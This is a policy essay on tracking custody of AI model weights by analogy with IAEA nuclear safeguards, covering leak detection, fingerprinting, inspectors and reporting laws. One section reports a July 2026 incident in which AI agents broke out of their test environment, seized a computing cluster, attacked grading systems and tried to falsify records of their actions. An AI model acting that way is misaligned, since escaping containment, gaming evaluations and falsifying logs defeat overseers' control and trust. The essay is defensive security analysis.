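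### Copy excluded, not excluded or indicated

The developer can then put the gap into one of three grades.

| Grade | What would justify it for weights | Nearest IAEA practice |
|---|---|---|
| Copy excluded | Reliable records or physical limits cover every route out, and less could have left than the smallest useful version | The seal is broken, but camera images cover the whole period and show that nobody opened the canister, so the earlier measurement stands |
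| Copy not excluded | Enough data could have left, or some routes have no coverage | Inspectors measure the material again; if they can't, it stays unverified |
| Copy indicated | Someone read the weights and a large transfer to an unknown address followed, or a matching model has turned up outside | Inspectors find material missing and look for an explanation |

The last grade still falls short of proof, since a large transfer may be a backup that somebody forgot to record.

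A gap in the custody of weights can stay in the middle grade permanently, and a developer with ordinary equipment failures might have several such gaps a year. The developer should be able to report them without implying a theft, much as a "not able to verify" finding by the IAEA's Board is not a finding of diversion.

After a security incident, companies usually say that they found no evidence of theft. When attackers compromised TanStack, a widely used open-source library, the breach affected two employee devices at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. NTD's *OpenAI Says No User Data Breached After Security Issue With Open-Source Library* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that its intellectual property was compromised.

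A statement that investigators found no evidence of theft is more informative if a theft would have been likely to leave evidence. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that someone took the weights. If its investigators would find signs of 90% of thefts and they find none, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If the logs were off and they would find signs of only 10% of thefts, it falls only to about 0.9%. The developer could truthfully publish the same statement in both cases.

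"Theft excluded" is a stronger claim because it means a theft could not have happened. Others can also check it if the developer publishes the cap, the length of the gap and the size of the smallest version of the model it considers useful.

### Looking for a copy outside

Just as the IAEA looks for undeclared material, a developer can compare suspicious models with its own. A hash can't identify an altered copy, so researchers have developed "fingerprints" meant to survive compression and further training.

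Some of these methods require the suspect file. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusal vectors, which are patterns in a model's internal activity associated with declining a request. In a test with six possible originals, the method identified the correct one for all 76 modified models. Even with no errors in 76 attempts, the true error rate could be up to about 4%. The test also included only models derived from one of the six, whereas a real search would mostly encounter models that weren't. More encouragingly, eight independently trained models had almost no similarity to each other.

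If the suspect model is available only as an online service, the developer has to identify it from its answers. The developer can prepare for this by training the model in advance to give a planted response to secret prompts. In tests of one such method, *DNF* (2026), freshly marked models always gave the planted response to the secret prompts and unrelated models never did. The marked models also gave it for 3 of 10,000 ordinary prompts. After further training of the kind a thief might do, the success rate fell to between 62% and 91%, depending on the model and the training data. The developer can make up for some of this drop by trying several secret prompts.

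False matches become a problem when a developer checks many services. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) measures both the share of derived models that a test detects and the share of unrelated models that it wrongly flags. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models, and a developer uses it to check 10,000 online services, one of which runs a stolen copy. The developer would get about 100 false matches along with the real one. A match is therefore a reason to look more closely, ideally with a different method. The models in that paper had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to the largest models.

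Someone could also fake a match. *SELF* (2025) describes an attack on fingerprints that depend on the input given to the models. By searching for a suitable input, the attacker raised the measured similarity of two independent models from 28% to 95% without changing either. A developer accusing a rival would be more convincing if it committed to its test inputs beforehand and let a third party run the test.

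For custody, the most useful mark is one that differs from copy to copy. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit code in one layer of a model, enough to record when and where the developer made that copy. The code took about a tenth of a second to compute, and they could still read it without error after further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. If the code survived, the developer could trace a stolen file to one entry on its list, much as a serial number identifies a canister. Each marked copy would have a different hash, so the list would need to include them all.

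All these methods require access to the suspect model's file or at least its answers. A spy agency that runs a stolen model on its own isolated computers gives investigators neither. Fingerprinting is therefore much better at catching a thief who publishes or sells a model than one who uses it privately, and finding no match is weak evidence that nobody has a copy.

### How leaks have come to light

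In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA models with approved researchers. About a week later, someone on the forum 4chan posted a link that let anyone download them.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Users noticed that it resembled the models of Mistral, a French developer. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked the model. It was a compressed version of an older model, and Mensch said it carried a watermark.

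Both leaks became public because somebody published the weights, and both started with people outside the company who had legitimate access to a copy. A thief who kept the weights private might never have been noticed, so the known cases are probably weak evidence of how common such theft is.

Developers may also not disclose a breach. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of its technology. According to CryptoSlate, executives told staff in April of that year but did not tell the public, who learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024. The hacker reportedly didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

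### Whether OpenAI's July 2026 incident touched weights

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated test environment. They attacked Hugging Face and, separately, OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI writes in its technical report that on 19 July agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster and access tokens for the service that stores its secrets. In the report's account of the incident, OpenAI does not say whether the agents read or copied any weights.

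The agents' apparent aims make a theft of weights less likely. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that the activity inside OpenAI targeted the automated systems that score its models. An outside review by the evaluation group METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the attack on Hugging Face mainly seemed meant to find out how the scoring worked. An agent trying to pass a test has little obvious use for a copy of a model. The files that OpenAI describes agents taking during the wider attack were also fairly small. One was 731 MB, less than a thousandth the size of a 1 TB model.

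But the agents had a lot of access for a long time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates their activity against the company's internal networks to 13–19 July. In six days, even a link capped at 100 megabits per second could carry about 6.5 TB. The agents also set up new load balancers, which direct internet traffic to servers, and this may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. If intruders can open new routes, the capacity of the old ones no longer limits how much data could have left, unless a physical cap covers all the routes. However, the cluster supported virtual machines for testing, and OpenAI does not say whether anyone could reach stored weights from it.

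The agents also tried to falsify records of what they had done. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. METR's review did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, so it can't show what happened there.

Based on what OpenAI has published, the right grade seems to be "copy not excluded", and nothing published indicates a theft. OpenAI may have internal records that would justify excluding a copy.

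In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. According to the technical report, OpenAI had locked down the weights of that model family by 23 July, but it later found another checkpoint, which it shut down on 29 July. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began to change the encryption keys. These steps seem meant mainly to stop anyone from running the models, but they would also make sense after a suspected theft. An up-to-date list of copies might have revealed the extra checkpoint sooner.

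### Responding to a suspected copy

The first priority is to stop any transfer still under way. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network, and on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. Agents took over the cluster 22 days later. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

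This puts the burden of proof in a sensible place, but data could leave for an hour before anyone had to pause anything. In that time, 4.5 TB could leave at 10 gigabits per second, or 45 GB at 100 megabits per second. The rule therefore protects weights much better when combined with a low cap.

The developer also has to make sure that the intruder is gone. A gap ends when the intruder has lost all access, which may be well after the logs start working again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July, agents running a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Rinberg and colleagues recommend being able to revoke access quickly. They also suggest letting a server send a message only in reply to a request from outside, so that a compromised server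 can't start a transfer on its own.

Changing the encryption keys can help if the thief took only an encrypted file. The developer can re-encrypt its own copies with a new key and destroy every copy of the old key. The stolen file would then be practically unreadable, provided the thief never obtained the old key and the encryption holds. If the thief already has readable weights, new keys protect only the developer's remaining copies.

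Nobody can cancel a readable copy of the weights the way they can cancel a cipher key. Replacing a key works because the people sending messages stop using the old one, but a thief can run a stolen model without anyone else's cooperation.

A stolen model loses some of its value as newer ones appear. Suppose the thief is a rival whose own models are a year behind. The theft saves it up to a year of work, but after that year it might have had an equally good model anyway. The advantage may last longer if the rival uses the stolen model to speed up its own research.

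The danger from misuse may not fall at the same rate. A model that can find flaws in widely used software remains dangerous until people have fixed those flaws, even if much better models exist by then. The developer still has an identical copy, so it can test what the thief could do with the safeguards removed. Besides making any legally required report, the developer can then warn the people most at risk and help them fix the weaknesses the model finds.

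## Who should keep the watch over weights

A developer that finds a gap in its custody record normally judges for itself how serious the gap is and decides whether to tell anyone. The developer may well be honest, but it has customers and investors to think about, and whoever caused the gap may be able to edit the record. Nuclear safeguards address a similar problem by giving the IAEA its own evidence. Published proposals for outside checks on AI mostly concern how models behave or how companies use chips, so applying them to the custody of weights requires some extrapolation.

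### How the IAEA gets its own evidence

The standard safeguards agreement lets inspectors do much more than read the operator's books. According to the IAEA, they can measure all the nuclear material themselves, check that the operator's instruments work and are calibrated, and apply their own seals and cameras. If a plant's scale reads 2% low, inspectors can find the error by weighing an object of known mass.

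Inspectors can also carry out some routine inspections without notice, on random dates. Suppose an operator switches off a monitor on one day in ten. The chance that at least one of 12 unannounced visits falls on such a day is:

$$1 - 0.9^{12} \approx 72\%$$

If the operator knew the visit dates, it would leave the monitor on on those days. Surprise visits are much less useful against a one-time event. If the monitor is off for a single day in the year, 12 visits have only about a 3% chance of catching it, so inspectors still depend on seals and cameras.

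The IAEA's director general appoints inspectors and its Board approves them, but a state must also agree to each one before they can work there. This gives the state some protection against spies, and presumably a way to keep out an inspector it finds too persistent.

Joint-use equipment is safeguards equipment that the IAEA shares with a state, a regional authority or an operator. The IAEA authorises each use separately, and a written arrangement sets out the procedures and any extra measures that keep the IAEA's conclusions independent.

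A meter that counts the bytes leaving an enclave would be a good instrument for the developer and the inspector to share. The developer needs live readings to stop a theft, and the inspector needs a record that the developer can't edit. One sealed meter could send the same signed readings to both. The inspector could test it by sending a 100 GB file through the meter and checking that the count rises by about 100 GB. If someone opened the part that holds the signing key, the readings would no longer qualify as independent evidence, as under the IAEA's rule for its own instruments.

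### Managed access

Inspectors sometimes need to enter places where they could learn secrets. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, a state can ask for managed access. The state and the agency then arrange the visit so that it doesn't spread information useful for making weapons, reveal commercial secrets, or break safety and security rules. They might agree to cover a control panel or follow a particular route.

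These arrangements give the state a say in how inspectors work, but they must not prevent the IAEA from doing what it must to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Centrifuge plants that enrich uranium to 5% or less have a similar arrangement. Inspectors can enter the centrifuge hall at short notice, look around, take radiation measurements and samples, and check seals. This should let them detect the diversion of a significant quantity, or secret enrichment above the declared level, without learning how the centrifuges work.

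### What a developer's own record lacks

By these standards, a developer with good controls has authentic data but little independent evidence. A signed log shows which machine produced it, but the company runs that machine, holds the signing key and chooses which logs to keep. A well-placed insider could change an entry before the machine signs it, and managers could blame an awkward discrepancy on a logging fault. Outsiders cannot make unannounced inspections. The company also decides what to tell the public. For example, OpenAI's executives did not tell the public about the 2023 breach of its messaging systems.

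An easy improvement would be to copy the mailbox declarations that some nuclear operators send. If the developer keeps its list of copies as a Merkle tree, it can send the root hash, only 32 bytes long, to an outside body every day. The outside body later picks a date at random, asks to see that day's list, and recalculates the hash. If anyone has changed an entry since then, the two hashes won't match. The hash alone reveals practically nothing about the models.

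This would stop the developer from rewriting its custody history unnoticed, but the outside body would also need evidence about the data leaving the enclave to detect unlisted copies.

### Three possible custodians

The table compares three arrangements for watching over weights. The comparison relies on analogy with nuclear practice because none of the three has a long record with weights.

| | Internal security staff | Outside auditor or government body | International inspectorate |
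|---|---|---|---|
| Can detect | Intrusions and odd transfers as they happen | Altered records, ignored alarms, unreported gaps | A state and its developer hiding something together |
| May miss | Tampering by people who control the logs | Short events between visits, unless it has its own meters | Fast thefts, and anything at a secret site |
| Main cost | Salaries and tools the developer needs anyway | Scarce specialists | Equipment that rival states all trust, and a treaty |
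| New risk | None, but existing insiders go unchecked | More people and computers for thieves to target | Inspectors from rival states near the weights |

Only internal staff are likely to stop a theft in progress. A thief can transfer a model's weights over a fast link within minutes, so stopping the theft depends on someone being on call, and an inspector who reads the logs a month later would be too late. An outside body is more useful for checking that staff were on call and responded to alarms, and that the company reported what they found.

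A government body can have legal powers that a private auditor lacks, such as the power to demand records. But the government may also want the model for its own intelligence agencies or armed forces, which would give the body a conflict of interest. An international inspectorate makes most sense under a treaty, where a government may be helping its own developer cheat.

Inspectors' time would probably be a small part of the cost. The IAEA can spend at most 50 person-days a year on routine inspections of a reactor or a sealed store. For a plant that handles plutonium, the limit depends on the amount. A plant with a throughput of 8,000 kg a year, and no larger inventory or capacity, has a limit of:

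$$30 \times \sqrt{8{,}000} \approx 2{,}680\ \text{person-days}$$

That is about seven inspectors working every day of the year. A dozen sites that store weights, if inspected as sealed stores, would need no more than 600 person-days of inspection, which the IAEA counts as two years of work for one inspector.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

The most developed plans for outside scrutiny would put evaluators inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this one of five principles for new legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slower development at the frontier.

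Some of this is happening voluntarily. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

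In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help attackers. Evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions. The reasoning is similar to that behind managed access, but Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, whereas a state can't use managed access to stop the IAEA from reaching an answer.

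A reviewer who has seen the full text can partly make up for redactions. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It reported five redactions and found that Anthropic had appropriately labelled the four made to protect intellectual property. It thought the label on the fifth should mention operational security as well as public safety. METR also considered whether any redaction mattered to its disagreements with the report, something readers of the redacted version couldn't have judged.

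Keeping evaluators financially independent is harder. Anthropic believes that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet it is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Together that averages at least $400 million a year, more than the IAEA paid for all the safeguards equipment on its register.

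Qualified people are also scarce, and they change jobs. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) examines how California should implement its frontier AI law. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under that law.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection applies well to weights, since a company about to sell shares has a reason to play down their theft. Amodei's call for legislation partly answers it, because a legal duty would be harder to drop than a voluntary promise.

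Access also varies. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert disobedience, had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such schemes may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

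None of these arrangements seems to be mainly about custody of weights. Accenture, for example, tests models and their safeguards. But Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and they could report incidents, so their work could also include a custody check. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. The IAEA's agreements specify both before inspectors arrive.

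A law could require outside evaluation. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision under which independent evaluators would test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. In early December 2026, the Senate was still negotiating with the House, whose version of the bill omits the provision, according to Mendelsohn (2026) in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The bill dies if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January 2027.

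### Whether inspectors would make theft easier

Every inspector and every device they install is a possible new route to the weights. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator that held weights or a detailed plan of a developer's defences would be an attractive target.

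The theft risk that inspectors add depends on who they are. Suppose 100 employees can read the weights, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of trying to steal them. The chance that at least one tries is about 9.5%. Adding six outside inspectors with the same access and the same 0.1% chance raises it to about 10.1%. If a rival government instead sends ten inspectors, each with a 10% chance of trying, the chance that at least one of the ten tries is 65%.

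Under managed access, an inspector can check custody without reading the weights. The developer's machines can calculate hashes while the inspector watches, and the inspector can examine seals and records on devices that never leave the site. The meter can sit outside the enclave and count encrypted traffic without being able to decrypt it. If it sends out 1 KB of readings a minute, someone who took control of it would need about 1,900 years to send out 1 TB at that rate. But an encryption key would fit in a single reading, so the meter must not be connected to the systems that hold keys.

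*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reaches a similar conclusion about chips. It argues that inspection methods designed to protect privacy could largely address the worries companies and states would have about spies and saboteurs. Some would still object to having inspectors or their equipment anywhere near sensitive information, but states accepted such access in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

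The reply is weaker in one respect, because an inspector could carry a whole model out on a memory card. Searches at the door and a ban on personal devices therefore matter more for weights. Separating custody checks from the study of a model's behaviour would also help. Studying behaviour requires extensive access to the model and checking custody requires almost none, so giving both jobs to one team adds risk that custody checks alone would not.

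Giving outsiders company equipment, as Anthropic has done with METR's staff, helps keep data inside the company. But in a custody check, it means they see only what the company's systems show them. A shared meter that both sides have tested and sealed seems a better compromise.

### Why treaty proposals count chips

Recent proposals for verifying international agreements on AI mostly track chips and computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets two aims for verification: checking that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. It proposes six layers of verification, including functions built into the chips.

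Another of its layers works rather like a material balance. Physically secured chips check whether the declared work is accurate, for instance by reproducing it. Power meters and other sensors provide an estimate of the data centre's total computing, and the declared uses should add up to that figure. If the estimate is 50 million chip-hours in a month and the declarations cover 47 million, the missing 3 million could be measurement error or a secret training run.

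*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes tracking existing chips and their supply chain. It lists securing weights against theft among the preparations that must start early, so it treats weights mainly as something to protect. This makes sense, because an inventory can reveal missing chips but not copied weights.

Counting computing still requires custody of the weights. To reproduce a declared job, the secured chips would presumably need the model's weights, so the inspectorate would need its own copy or supervised use of the developer's. Either way, someone has to guard the copy used for verification.

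Baker's history of nuclear verification gives some support for starting small. The strongest systems have had no known major failures, although they have faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. All of them grew out of weaker ones. Nonproliferation inspections, for example, covered only research reactors before they extended to all of a state's nuclear facilities. A system for weights could similarly begin with daily hashes and one shared meter. Amodei welcomes US steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China, which would be another modest start, though it would carry only what each side chooses to report.

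### What developers have to report

AI laws mostly set a higher bar than the IAEA's special report, which a state owes as soon as removal has become possible.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Unauthorised access to model weights or their removal counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A thief could therefore copy a model's weights and keep them for years without the theft itself triggering a report.

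New York's legislature set a broader reporting trigger than California's when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Developers had to report theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. They had 72 hours from learning of the incident, or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that it had occurred. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that kept the 72-hour deadline but moved the act closer to California's, so the final trigger is probably narrower. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

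The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and asks for a first report within five days. It also covers cases where the developer only reasonably suspects that its model's involvement led to the breach.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
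|---|---|---|
| SB 53, as enacted | Access to or removal of weights that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Theft or unauthorised access that shows increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| IAEA special report | Possible loss above an agreed amount, or a change that makes removal possible | Without delay |

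Suppose attackers disable a gateway's controls on 1 March and the developer notices on 2 March. On 10 March it finds proof that they copied the weights, but nobody is hurt. SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft. New York's original text would require a report by 13 March if the theft showed the necessary increase in risk, and the EU code would require one by 15 March. Either deadline could be earlier if the developer had a well-founded suspicion before 10 March. A rule modelled on the special report would require the developer to report on 2 March, because the disabled controls had made it possible to remove the weights.

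Singer and colleagues write that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A duty to report every gap would go too far, since most gaps are harmless faults. To avoid trivial reports, the IAEA agrees with each state on the minimum loss that must be reported. For weights, the minimum could be the size of the smallest version of the model that still works well. The developer would then report every gap except those it can grade as "copy excluded", which it would only log.

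Such reports would have to be confidential at first, because disclosing an unresolved gap would help attackers. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law. An early report would also let the authorities ask for logs and meter readings before the developer routinely deletes them.
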